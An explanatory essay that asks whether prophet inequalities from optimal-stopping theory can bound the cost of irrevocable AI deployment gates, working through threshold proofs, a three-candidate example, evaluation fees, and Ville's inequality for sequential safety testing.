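# Prophet inequalities and irrevocable AI deployment gates: can they bound the cost of deciding without recall?

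## Deployment gates, stopping rules and the prophet benchmark

A prophet inequality is a theorem about someone who meets uncertain offers one at a time, has to take or refuse each on the spot, and can't go back to one already refused. The classic result is that this person can expect to earn at least half of what a rival who foresaw every offer would earn. Mathematicians proved it in the late 1970s, and economists and computer scientists have since used it mostly to study selling and pricing.

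AI developers make a decision that looks similar. They test a model, then use the results to decide whether to release it or hold it back. If a developer can't undo that choice, it seems to be in the same position as the person with the offers, and a guarantee of half the value achievable with perfect hindsight would be remarkable. Whether the guarantee applies depends on what the developer is choosing between, and there is more than one plausible answer to that.

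### What a deployment gate is

A deployment gate is a point at which a developer uses evaluation results, such as how much a model helps a novice plan laboratory work, to approve the model for release or halt it. The publicly documented gates are part of safety frameworks, which AI companies began to publish voluntarily in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with such a framework, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

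Most of these frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, usually by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks or by automating AI research. The developer then tests its models against the threshold, typically before deployment but also during training and afterwards. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards, and if they aren't good enough, the developer doesn't deploy it. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and nine contained conditions for halting deployment. The startup Magic had only the thresholds, and the Korean company Naver had only the halting conditions.

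OpenAI's deployment gate is fairly typical. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the same requirement also applies during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on a model, assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a separate governance framework to match new laws in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. By August, the company was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's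 *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can therefore pass the gate for internal use and still face another before public release.

Anthropic has moved away from a fixed rule for pausing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a new release doesn't automatically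 bring a new report. Each report explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

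That weighing of benefit against risk is close to what mathematicians call a payoff. A candidate is any model, or version of a model, that a developer could release, and its payoff is the net value of releasing it, benefit minus harm. A developer that halts everything gets a payoff of zero. A capability threshold alone covers only harm. Anthropic's determination covers both benefit and harm, but the company promises an explanation rather than a figure. Applying a theorem about payoffs requires the figure, or at least requires that one exist.

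### The vocabulary of stopping

The basic terms are easy to explain with an example from *Prophet Inequalities*, a draft textbook by Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2025), in which someone is trying to find a new owner for a used bicycle. Suppose the owner wants to sell it, and buyers arrive one by one over a month.

A stopping rule determines when to accept an offer, based only on what the decider has seen so far. One example is "Take $100 or more in the first two weeks, and anything after that." "Take the best offer of the month" doesn't qualify, because nobody can tell which offer is best until the month is over. The simplest kind of stopping rule is a threshold rule, which accepts the first offer at or above a level the decider fixes in advance, such as $100.

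Recall is the ability to go back and accept an offer rejected earlier. The seller has recall if Monday's buyer, turned away at $90, will still pay $90 on Friday. The classic problem allows no recall, so a value the decider passes over is, in the textbook's words, "lost forever". This makes the problem hard, because with free and unlimited recall the seller could wait for the last buyer and then choose the highest offer of the month.

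The prophet is an imagined decider who sees every offer in advance and takes the best. If the month's offers will be $60, $110 and $90, the prophet refuses $60 and takes $110. No real seller can do this, so the prophet is only a benchmark.

A decider who knows the distribution of an offer knows which values it could take and how likely each one is, just as a gambler knows the odds on a fair die without knowing how it will land. Offers are independent when the value of one gives no information about the value of another. Two buyers' offers are independent if each buyer settles their bid by a private coin toss, but not if both have just read that bicycle prices are collapsing.

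The competitive ratio is the share of the prophet's expected payoff that a stopping rule is guaranteed to earn on average. A rule with a competitive ratio of one half averages at least $50 whenever the prophet would average $100. The rule might do much better than half in a particular market, because its competitive ratio is based on the least favourable odds possible.

### What the theorem states

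Take any number *n* of offers, with values *V*₁, *V*₂, …, *V*ₙ. None of them is negative, they are independent, and the decider knows all their distributions at the start. The offers arrive in turn, the decider learns the value of each on arrival, and accepting one ends the process. The prophet inequality is the statement that some stopping rule always satisfies

E[payoff of the rule] ≥ ½ · E[max(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ)],

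where E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that chance might do. The right-hand side is half of the prophet's expected payoff. A threshold rule with a single level is enough to secure it, and no rule of any kind can promise a larger share across all possible inputs. Correa and colleagues trace the result to Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston, who had themselves shown only that the right fraction lay somewhere between a quarter and a half, and who credited the exact figure to D. J. H. Garling. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that one threshold suffices.

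The guarantee concerns averages, as a small case from the same textbook shows. Two offers come in turn, each equally likely to be worth 1 or 2. The prophet gets 2 unless both offers are worth 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so the prophet averages 1.75. A decider with a fixed threshold of 2 gets 2 in three quarters of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 1.5, or about 86 percent of the prophet's average. That is well over half, but when both offers are worth 1, the decider refuses both and gets nothing while the prophet gets 1. The theorem allows this even if that bad draw is the only one the decider ever gets, which matters for a developer that makes a few very large release decisions rather than thousands of small ones.

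The same case also shows that a stopping rule needn't be a threshold rule. A decider who takes the first offer if it is worth 2, and otherwise takes whatever comes second, averages 1.75, which matches the prophet. The decider lowers the standard after the first offer, which a single fixed threshold doesn't allow.

### Three readings of a gate

To apply these results to a deployment gate, we have to define the offers. The safety frameworks don't define them, since their writers had no reason to think in these terms. There are at least three possible interpretations.

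On reading A, candidates arrive in turn and the developer ships one of them. Each offer is a candidate, and its value is the payoff of releasing it. Losing an offer means shelving that candidate for good, which leaves the developer with a later one or with nothing. This reading fits the theorem most directly. It closely resembles an application that Correa and colleagues give, in which a firm filling one critical position must accept or reject each applicant before interviewing the rest. Here the position is the release and the applicants are models. The fit depends on whether developers do in fact lose the models they shelve.

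On reading B, one model is ready and the developer is deciding when to release it. Each offer is now a possible release date, and its value is the payoff of releasing on that date. A developer who waits loses the use people would have had from the model in the meantime, and perhaps a lead over competitors, but still has the model, possibly with better safeguards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats the arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a similar timing problem. For many settings of his models, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He considers a single technology whose value changes over time, rather than a line of rival candidates.

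On reading C, the developer tests one model repeatedly until it approves or halts it. This is probably the closest reading to the text of the frameworks, with their thresholds and rounds of evaluation. The word "offer" fits badly here, and its nearest equivalent is the chance, after each round of tests, to approve the model on the evidence so far. Passing up that chance takes time and further testing but loses little else, because the evidence stays on file and the next round adds to it. The developer loses by reaching a wrong verdict, either halting a model that would have done good and forgoing the payoff, or approving one that does harm. A prophet would know whether the model was worth releasing, but would have no set of offers from which to pick the best.

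*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) gives a rule of this third kind for releasing a single output of an AI system, not a whole model. The system produces one attempt after another, and a verifier scores each attempt. The method ranks each new score against a fixed pool of reference scores. For example, a score higher than all 99 in a pool ranks 1 in 100. The method converts the rank into a number, which is large when the rank is unusually good, and multiplies a running total of evidence by it. The total starts at 1, and the system releases the current attempt once it reaches 1/α, where α is a safety level that the user picks. With α at 5 percent, the threshold is 20. If the system runs out of rounds first, it abstains. The rule's guarantee limits false releases but doesn't compare the result with what a prophet would have obtained.

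The readings can disagree about the same events. For example, a developer might test a model in the spring, hold it back, and release a modified version in the autumn. On reading A, the developer turned down one offer and accepted another, and it matters a great deal whether the spring version would have been worth more. On reading B, it had a single model throughout and lost half a year by waiting. On reading C, it kept testing until the evidence was good enough, and all that matters is whether the verdict was right.

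### Two separate literatures

Nobody appears to have published an application of prophet inequalities to AI deployment gates. The theorem and its proposed use come from separate literatures. Computer scientists took up the theorem in earnest in 2007 to design markets and set prices. *Prophet Inequality with Competing Agents* (2021) mentions work on it "within the AI community", but that work concerns e-commerce and pricing schemes. The paper's own contribution is a model in which several deciders compete for the same stream of offers, so each one's best strategy depends on what the others do. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026) presents the theorem as a revenue management tool and examines what a seller gains from a cautious forecast of the best offer to come.

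The frameworks grew out of corporate risk management. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine elements that recur across them, including the security of model weights and the timing of evaluations, but comparing the model at the gate with models that might come after it is not one of them. This counts somewhat against reading A as a description of what developers think they are doing. It doesn't show that the reading is wrong about the position they are in, because a seller can lose a buyer for good without knowing any stopping theory.

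### A running example

Only Reading A can be quantified directly. Suppose a developer will have three candidates in a fixed order and can ship only one.

| Candidate | Payoff if released | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | certain |
| 2 | 100, otherwise 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 200, otherwise 0 | 1/5 |

The units are arbitrary. The developer knows the whole table, including the distributions, before it begins. It learns how candidates 2 and 3 turn out only when each reaches the gate, where evaluation shows the payoff exactly. The outcomes are independent, so a success with candidate 2 would leave candidate 3's chance of success at one in five. No candidate can do net harm. There is no recall, so if the developer passes over candidate 1, it can't go back for the 40, and if it passes over all three, it ends with zero.

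The developer decides on the first candidate before it learns anything about the other two. It can take 40 now, or give that up for a chance at 100 and, if it misses or refuses the 100, a smaller chance at 200.

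## The case for the bound: one threshold secures half the hindsight value

A firm filling a critical post, or an owner selling a bicycle, can work out a single threshold before anyone arrives and accept the first candidate or offer that reaches it. Research on prophet inequalities showed that this is enough to secure the half guarantee.

Krengel and Sucheston came to this result from pure probability theory and published it in 1978 in "On Semiamarts, Amarts, and Processes with Finite Value". They also seem to have introduced the prophet, in a 1977 abstract, "How to Bet Against a Prophet". The single threshold came later, when Samuel-Cahn (1984), in *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables*, set it at the median of the best offer, the level that offer is equally likely to exceed or fall below.

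Single-threshold rules are attractive because people already use them. A seller who posts a take-it-or-leave-it price of $100 is following one, and never has to ask buyers what the item is worth to them. *Recent Developments in Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Foncea and colleagues, 2018) describes designing posted prices and finding good stopping rules as equivalent problems.

The decider also needs little information to set the threshold, which depends only on how good the best offer is likely to be. Correa and colleagues point out in their textbook that the decider doesn't need to know the order in which offers will come, or even which offer is which when it arrives. On reading A, where candidates arrive in turn and the developer ships one, the developer would fix a payoff in advance and ship the first candidate to reach it. It wouldn't have to predict which candidate would be ready first,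 and it wouldn't reopen the debate about standards for each new one.

### Finding the best rule by working backwards

An ordinary decider, unlike a prophet, can't see future offers. If the decider knows every distribution and the order of the offers, backward induction gives the best possible strategy by solving the last decision first and working back from there.

At the last offer there is nothing left to wait for, so the decider takes whatever comes and expects its average value. At the offer before that, the decider compares the value in hand with this average and goes for the larger. The result is an expected payoff from the second-to-last offer onwards, which becomes the standard for the offer before it, and so on back to the start. If *W*ᵢ is the expected payoff of playing on from offer *i*, then

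*W*ₙ = E[*V*ₙ] and *W*ᵢ = E[max(*V*ᵢ, *W*ᵢ₊₁)],

and the best rule accepts offer *i* when *V*ᵢ is at least *W*ᵢ₊₁. No stopping rule earns more than *W*₁ on average.

In the running example, candidate 3 is worth 200 one time in five and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 40 on average. If candidate 2 succeeds, the developer ships it, because 100 is more than the 40 expected from candidate 3. If candidate 2 fails, the developer moves on to candidate 3. Reaching candidate 2 is therefore worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70 on average. Since candidate 1 is worth only 40, the developer shelves it at the first gate.

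The prophet ships candidate 3 whenever it will succeed, which contributes ⅕ × 200 = 40. When candidate 3 will fail, the prophet ships candidate 2 if it will succeed (⅘ × ½ × 100 = 40) and candidate 1 otherwise (⅘ × ½ × 40 = 16). The total is 96, so the best rule earns 26 less than the prophet, or about 73 percent as much.

That settles this case, but we needed the whole table to do it, and the calculation doesn't show how the best rule would compare with a prophet in any other case. We need the threshold argument for that.

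### Why one threshold is enough

Let E[max] be the prophet's expected payoff, the average value of the best offer, and let the threshold *T* be half of E[max]. Rainer Wittmann proved in 1995 that this threshold secures at least half the prophet's expected payoff, and Robert Kleinberg and Matthew Weinberg later found the same result independently. Let *p* be the probability that at least one offer reaches *T*.

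Any offer the decider accepts is worth at least *T*, so we can split the decider's earnings into a base, which is the first *T* units, and a bonus, which is anything above *T*. If *T* is the price of a bicycle, the base is the seller's revenue, and the bonus is the bicycle's value to the buyer minus the price.

The base is easy. The decider accepts something with probability *p*, so the base contributes *pT* on average.

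Offer *i* yields a bonus if its value is above *T* and the decider hasn't already stopped. Whether the decider has stopped depends only on the earlier offers, which are independent of offer *i*. So the expected bonus from offer *i* is the probability that the decider hasn't stopped before it arrives, multiplied by E[(*V*ᵢ − *T*)⁺], where the superscript plus means that negative differences count as zero.

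How likely is the decider to be still free? If no offer in the whole sequence reaches *T*, the decider is free throughout, and this happens with probability 1 − *p*. So at every offer the chance of being free is at least 1 − *p*, and the total expected bonus is at least

(1 − *p*) × (E[(*V*₁ − *T*)⁺] + … + E[(*V*ₙ − *T*)⁺]).

The excesses of all the offers add up to at least the excess of the best one, which on average is at least E[max] − *T*. Putting the base and the bonus together gives

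E[payoff of the rule] ≥ *pT* + (1 − *p*)(E[max] − *T*).

Since *T* is half of E[max], the second bracket also equals *T*. The right-hand side becomes *pT* + (1 − *p*)*T*, which is *T* for any *p*. So the decider expects at least half of what the prophet expects.

The proof works because the threshold balances two risks. If *p* is high, the decider will probably stop and get at least *T*, but may miss something better later. If *p* is low, the decider will often end up with nothing, but will nearly always be free to accept a very good offer when one arrives.

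In the running example, *T* is 48. Candidate 2 or candidate 3 reaches it with probability 0.6, so the base is 0.6 × 48 = 28.8. Candidate 2 exceeds the threshold by 52 half the time, for an average bonus of 26. Candidate 3 exceeds it by 152 one time in five, but the developer is still free to ship it only half the time, so the average bonus is 15.2. The total is 70, which matches the best rule and is much more than the guaranteed 48. The guarantee is lower because the proof treats the developer as free only 40 percent of the time at each gate, but the developer is always free at candidate 2.

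Samuel-Cahn's median threshold relies on the same inequality. If *p* is one half, the right-hand side is half of E[max] for any *T*. If the best value has a large probability of equalling its median, the decider may have to refuse offers exactly at the threshold, or toss a coin to decide on them. Any threshold between the median and half of E[max] also works, which leaves some room for error. In the running example, the best candidate is worth 40, 100 or 200 with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent, so the median is 100 and half of E[max] is 48. Every threshold from 48 to 100 leads to the same decisions.

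Bayrak, Pınar and Vohra (2026), in *Prophet Inequalities via Linear Programming*, derive the one-half bound in another way, which may be more intuitive. The decider works out how often the prophet takes each offer, then takes each one half as often. The prophet ships candidates 1, 2 and 3 in 40, 40 and 20 percent of cases, so the developer aims for 20, 20 and 10 percent. It uses a weighted coin to ship candidate 1 in 20 percent of cases. In the remaining 80 percent it sees candidate 2, which succeeds half the time, and it ships half of those successes. It then reaches candidate 3 in 60 percent of all cases, sees it succeed in 12 percent, and ships it in 10 percent. Its average payoff is 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 48.

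The decider can always take each offer half as often as the prophet does. The prophet takes only one offer, so under this plan the decider has stopped before any given offer at most half the time. That leaves the decider free to accept the offer at least half the time, which is enough. No sensible developer would follow this plan, since it means rejecting good candidates to meet a quota, but it earns exactly half the prophet's value in every case.

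### Why no rule can guarantee more

Two offers are enough to show that half is the limit. The first is worth 1 for certain. The second is worth 100 with probability 1/100, and otherwise nothing. A decider gets 1 on average whether they take the first offer or wait for the second, so no rule does better than 1. The prophet takes the 100 when it is coming and the 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99.

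If we replace the 100 with 1/ε and its probability with ε, the prophet averages 2 − ε while the decider still averages 1. As ε shrinks towards zero, the decider's share falls towards one half but never reaches it. Hill and Kertz proved in *Ratio Comparisons of Supremum and Stop Rule Expectations* that with finitely many offers, the best rule earns strictly more than half of the prophet's average.

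Their proof also shows why this example is the worst one. They start with any sequence of offers and replace the first with a sure amount equal to the decider's expected payoff from continuing. This can only lower the decider's share of the prophet's payoff. They then merge the last two offers into one long shot that is worth as much to the decider, which lowers the share again or leaves it unchanged. Repeating this eventually leaves a sure amount followed by a long shot, as in the example.

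So the guarantee is weakest for a developer that has a decent candidate now and a small chance of a vastly better one later, which could plausibly describe a frontier AI company. A developer whose candidates are all worth about the same has much less to lose from deciding without recall.

### What can happen in a single run

Everything so far concerns averages, but a developer that follows the best rule in the running example ends with nothing whenever candidates 2 and 3 both fail, which happens 40 percent of the time. Here is how the possible endings compare.

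| Final payoff | Prophet | Best rule, or threshold of 48 | Ship candidate 1 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 40% | never |
| 40 | 40% | never | always |
| 100 | 40% | 50% | never |
| 200 | 20% | 10% | never |
| Average | 96 | 70 | 40 |

Shipping candidate 1 is the only choice that never leaves the developer with nothing, and it earns 42 percent of the prophet's average. So a developer that insists on a guarantee of at least half that average here has to accept some risk of ending with nothing.

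The risk of ending with nothing can be far higher than 40 percent. Suppose the first candidate is worth 40 for certain, and the second is worth 1,000 with probability one in ten and nothing otherwise. The prophet averages 136. The best rule rejects the first candidate because the second is worth 100 on average. A threshold at half the prophet's average, or 68, also rejects it. Both rules earn 74 percent of the prophet's average but end with nothing nine times out of ten.

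The median threshold does better in this respect. Kleinberg and Weinberg's version of the proof compares probabilities instead of averages. It shows that a decider using the median threshold reaches any given value at least half as often as the prophet does. If the prophet always gets something, this decider gets something at least half the time. In the example with the 1,000, the median rule has the developer ship the 40 at random, with probability four ninths. The developer then averages about 73, which is less than the best rule's 100 but still above 68, and ends with nothing half the time. That is still a large risk, and it is about as far as the theory goes in limiting bad luck.

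A developer can build its dislike of risk into the payoffs. If it values each payoff at its square root, for example, going from 0 to 40 matters more than going from 160 to 200. Candidate 1 is then worth 6.3 and continuing is worth 6.4, so the developer would be almost indifferent, and a slightly more cautious one would ship candidate 1. The theorem still applies to these adjusted payoffs, but it then guarantees half of the prophet's average adjusted payoff, which isn't the same as half of the net benefit to the world.

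### Measuring the loss as a ratio or a difference

Half of what a prophet would earn might be a little or a lot. Hill and Kertz (1981), in *Additive comparisons of stop rule and supremum expectations*, bound the absolute loss. If the payoffs are independent and all lie between *a* and *b*, the prophet's expected payoff exceeds that of the best stopping rule by at most (*b* − *a*)/4.

This difference bound is also the best possible. If a sure ½ is followed by an even chance of 1 or 0, the decider averages ½ with either choice. The prophet gets 1 half the time and ½ otherwise, for an average of ¾, so the gap is exactly ¼. Hill and Kertz also describe the bound as a bet in which the prophet pays the decider (*b* − *a*)/8 at the start, making the game at least fair to the decider. An eighth is enough because the payment lowers the prophet's total and raises the decider's, which narrows the gap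 by twice the payment.

The payoffs in the running example lie between 0 and 200, so the difference bound caps the loss at 50. The half guarantee caps it at 48, half the hindsight value of 96. The actual loss is 26. The two caps are so close here only by coincidence.

The difference bound holds for the best rule, but a single threshold can miss it by a wide margin. Suppose the first candidate is worth a sure 50 and the second is worth 100 with probability 99 percent and otherwise nothing. The prophet averages 99.5, so the threshold is 49.75, and the developer ships the 50. That barely satisfies the half guarantee, while waiting would have been worth 99 on average, and any sensible developer would have waited. The single threshold is designed to give a guarantee across all cases, and it can be a poor way to decide a particular one.

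To see how the ratio and the difference are related, suppose every payoff lies between 0 and 1. The first offer pays *x* for certain, and the second pays 1 with probability *x* and 0 otherwise. The best rule earns *x* on average, and the prophet earns 2*x* − *x*². This is the most the prophet can earn on any independent offers for which the best rule earns *x*.

| Best rule's expected payoff | Prophet's, at most | Decider's share, at least | Loss, at most |
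|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 50% | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 67% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 91% | 0.09 |

The guaranteed share of the hindsight value is lowest when the stakes are small compared with the best possible payoff, and the absolute loss is then tiny. The absolute loss is largest when the stakes are intermediate, and the decider is then guaranteed at least two thirds of the hindsight value.

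Whether the ratio or the difference bound is more useful depends on what the developer wants to know. The ratio doesn't depend on the units and needs no upper limit on payoffs, which is an advantage when nobody can say how much good the best possible model would do. With the difference bound, raising the upper limit on payoffs from 200 to 1,000 raises the maximum loss from 50 to 250, so a developer who can't set that limit has no bound on the loss.

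The difference is more useful than the share when the developer could reduce the loss. Bayrak and colleagues note that the closer the share is to one, the less perfect information about the future is worth. The developer in the running example earns 73 percent of what a prophet would, a shortfall of 26 units. A perfect forecast of its candidates would therefore be worth at most 26 units. Free and unlimited recall would also be worth 26 units, since it would let the developer match the prophet. The developer can compare that figure with the cost of better forecasting or of keeping old candidates available, which it can't do with the percentage alone.

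The ratio also depends on where we set zero. If we add 100 to every outcome in the running example, including failure and halting, the best rule earns 170 and the prophet 196. The ratio rises from 73 to 87 percent, although the developer faces the same choices and still earns 26 less than the prophet.

The guarantee fares even worse when the decider is minimising costs instead of maximising gains. Azar, Biran and Fiat (2026), in *Multi Choice Min Prophet*, study a decider who must accept one offer and wants the cheapest, like a traveller waiting to buy a plane ticket. No fixed ratio to the prophet's price can be guaranteed, even when all the prices come from the same distribution. For a simple example with two different distributions, suppose the first price is 1 for certain and the second is 0 with probability 99 percent and 100 otherwise. The traveller pays 1 on average either way, while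 the prophet pays 0.01 on average. The ratio grows without limit as the high price becomes rarer and higher. A developer that had to ship something and counted only the harm would be in the traveller's position. The guarantee of half the prophet's value depends on counting net payoffs, with none below zero.

### Better guarantees for friendlier sequences

A sure thing followed by a long shot is a hard sequence, but it can't occur when every offer has the same distribution. In that case, the guaranteed share rises to about 0.745. Kertz showed in 1986 that no rule can guarantee more, and in 2017 José Correa and others found a rule that achieves it.

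To guarantee 0.745 of the prophet's average, the decider has to start with a high threshold and lower it as the remaining chances run out. A fixed threshold guarantees less. Suppose there are 100 offers, each worth 1, except that each has a one in 10,000 chance of being worth 100. The prophet averages nearly 2. A decider who accepts a 1 takes the first offer and averages about 1.01, while one who holds out for 100 averages slightly less than 1. Deciding at random whether to accept each 1 helps, and in general a single threshold with this kind of randomization guarantees about 0.632.

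*Mean-only Prophet Inequalities* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a decider can do this knowing only the number of offers and the prophet's expected payoff. The simplest version starts with a threshold equal to that payoff and lowers it in a straight line to zero, so a seller halfway through the month would ask for half that payoff. If every offer comes from the same distribution, this guarantees 0.6906 of the prophet's expected payoff. A better-shaped curve guarantees 0.7419, almost as much as a decider could secure knowing the full distribution.

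The other favorable case is a random order, where the offers may have different distributions but every order of arrival is equally likely. The exact limit is still unknown. Feng and colleagues have the best guarantee so far, 0.6902, slightly above the previous record of 0.688, which came from a rule that used the full distributions. *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (2026) cites a proof that no rule can guarantee more than 0.7254. The upper bound is 0.7235 for a decider who doesn't learn which offer is which.

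A decider who can choose the order does even better. The same paper gives a rule that guarantees just over 0.745 of the hindsight value, within 0.00045 of the known upper bound.

| Order and distributions | Best guarantee known | Known ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, any distributions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random order | 0.6902 | 0.7254 |
| Decider chooses the order | 0.7450 | 0.7454 |
| Identical distributions | 0.7454 | 0.7454 |

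Order makes a big difference in the running example. If all six orders are equally likely, the best rule averages about 80 instead of 70. If the developer can choose the order, it should test candidate 3 first, then candidate 2, then candidate 1. It then earns 96, the same as the prophet. The textbook by Correa and colleagues proves that, for any set of offers that each pay either one known amount or nothing, the developer can match the prophet by checking them from the largest prize down and taking the first that pays.

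A developer may not be able to count on these better figures, so one half is still the safe figure for a sequence of new models. Several versions of one model, trained in nearly the same way, might have roughly identical distributions. Successive generations don't, because each is usually more capable than the one before, with more potential for both benefit and harm. They also don't arrive in random order. A developer could choose the order in which to test versions it has already trained, but if it keeps them all on its servers, rejecting one probably wouldn't mean losing it.

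### What a fee for each look changes

The classic theorem assumes that looking at offers is free, but evaluating a frontier model takes money and time. *Difference Prophet Inequalities for [0,1]-Valued I.I.D. Random Variables with Cost for Observations* (Kösters, 2004) settled the case where payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and come from the same distribution, and each look has a fixed fee. The prophet also pays this fee for every offer up to and including the one taken. Samuel-Cahn had tackled the problem in 1992, but the proof had a gap and some of the bounds were wrong.

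A fee weakens the difference bound but does not remove it. Without a fee, the loss on identical offers is always below ¼, and is at most about 0.06 with two offers and 0.09 with four. With a fee of any size, those limits rise to about 0.15 and 0.25, and the loss stays below 1/e, or about 0.37, for any number of offers.

When each look at an offer has a cost, even the best rule may not secure half the prophet's average, or any other positive share of it. Suppose each look costs 0.1 and each offer is worth 1 with probability one in ten and 0 otherwise. Each look then brings in, on average, exactly what it costs, so the best rule earns zero. With ten or more offers, the prophet averages 0.31, mainly by paying for further looks only when a success is near enough to be worth the fees.

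The offers in the running example aren't identical, so Kösters' bounds don't cover it, but we can solve it the same way as before. With a fee of 10 for each candidate evaluated, the best rule earns 45 and the prophet 78. With a fee of 20, the best rule earns 20 and the prophet 60. The loss has grown from 26 to 40, and the developer's share has dropped to a third, well below the half that the theorem guarantees when evaluation is free.

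## The case that a gate is a statistical test of one model

On reading C, the model's harmfulness is a fixed but unknown fact, and every evaluation result is evidence about it. The developer therefore needs a limit on how often the gate approves a model it should have halted, and statisticians have had good methods for setting such limits since the 1940s. This is more useful than a guarantee of half the prophet's payoff, which doesn't help much when there is only one model to choose.

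### Why foresight is worth so little here

Suppose we force reading C into the theorem's terms by treating each round of testing as an offer and releasing the model as accepting it. Every offer then has the same value because it is the same model. The best of ten offers is worth no more than the first, so a developer that could see the payoff would match the prophet at the first gate.

The developer keeps testing only because it can't see the payoff. An all-knowing prophet can see it, and no stopping rule can make up for that advantage. A fairer benchmark is the noise-limited prophet, who sees every evaluation result in advance but not the payoff. Because the developer keeps its earlier results, by the end of testing it knows everything this prophet knew at the start and can make the same decision.

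The developer's best rule therefore falls short of the noise-limited prophet by at most the money the programme costs plus the value lost to delay. For example, if each trial costs 0.02 units, a programme of 500 trials costs 10 units, so the shortfall is at most 10 units before counting any delay.

### Keeping one running total

Testing the same model repeatedly creates its own problem. Suppose a model is unacceptable if it gives a harmful response to at least 2 percent of one kind of dangerous request. A developer could run 149 independent trials and approve the model only if no response is harmful. A model with a harmful-response rate of exactly 2 percent would pass 4.9 percent of the time, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.049.

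But if the developer sees a failure and runs a fresh set of 149, the same model has a second chance to pass by luck. After ten sets, the probability that at least one was clean is about 40 percent. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* includes a general proof that if every look carries at least some fixed chance of a misleading pass, however small, a system that keeps looking will eventually release something bad.

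A sequential test avoids this by putting all the evidence, good and bad, into one running total. Abraham Wald developed such tests in the 1940s for quality control. The total is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results so far would be under two hypotheses. Let's say a harmful model has a rate of 2 percent and a safe one has a rate of 0.5 percent. A clean response has probability 0.995 if the model is safe and 0.98 if it is harmful, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. A harmful response multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, which is one quarter. After *c* clean responses and *f* harmful ones, the ratio is

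(0.995/0.98)ᶜ × (1/4)ᶠ.

The developer starts at 1 and approves the model if the ratio reaches 20.

The reason for choosing 20 is a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939. Think of the ratio as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on every response. If the model's true rate is 2 percent, the bets are exactly fair, because

0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × (0.005/0.02) = 0.995 + 0.005 = 1.

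The gambler's money can't fall below zero and on average it stays at $1. So a gambler who quits on reaching $20 can't get there more than one time in 20, or the average would be above $1. If the true rate is higher than 2 percent, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is smaller still. Ville's inequality is the general version:

P(the ratio ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the model is harmful.

The developer can check the total after every response, pause testing for a month, or continue after a week of bad results, and the chance that it ever approves a harmful model is still at most 5 percent. Statisticians call a running total with this property an e-process.

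### What the test costs

With no failures, the ratio first reaches 20 after 198 trials. This is 49 more than the one-off test requires, because the developer is allowed to continue after a failure. A single failure divides the ratio by four, and the developer needs 92 more trials without a failure to make up for it.

We can also work out what happens to models with different true rates if the developer is willing to test forever.

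| True harmful-response rate | Chance of eventual approval | Average trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 198 |
| 0.5% | 100% | about 370 |
| 1% | 100% | about 2,550 |
| 1.5% | about 22% | no finite average |
| 2% | about 5% | no finite average |

The model at 1.5 percent is acceptable by the developer's standard, but the test will probably never approve it. Ville's inequality limits only wrong approvals, so a gate that approved nothing would also satisfy it.

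It also doesn't limit the share of approved models that are bad, which depends on how many bad models reach the gate. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) considers a pool of 1,000 unacceptable candidates and ten acceptable ones. A gate that wrongly approved 5 percent of the unacceptable candidates would let through about 50 of them and at most ten acceptable ones, so at least five in six of the approved models would be bad.

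Pollanen asks how many tests a candidate from this pool must pass before the developer can be 99 percent confident in it. Each test passes a bad candidate 30 percent of the time and fails a good one 5 percent of the time. If the tests err independently, eight are enough, and 66 percent of the good candidates survive. If the tests tend to miss the same flaws, the number rises quickly. With a correlation of 0.3 between the tests' underlying scores, the gate needs 74 tests and keeps 30 percent of the good candidates. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs 5,182 tests and keeps fewer than one in ten. These figures come from a statistical model rather than measurements, and a frontier developer presumably doesn't have 100 bad models for every good one. But its benchmarks may well resemble each other, and the 198 trials in our example are enough only if the trials are independent.

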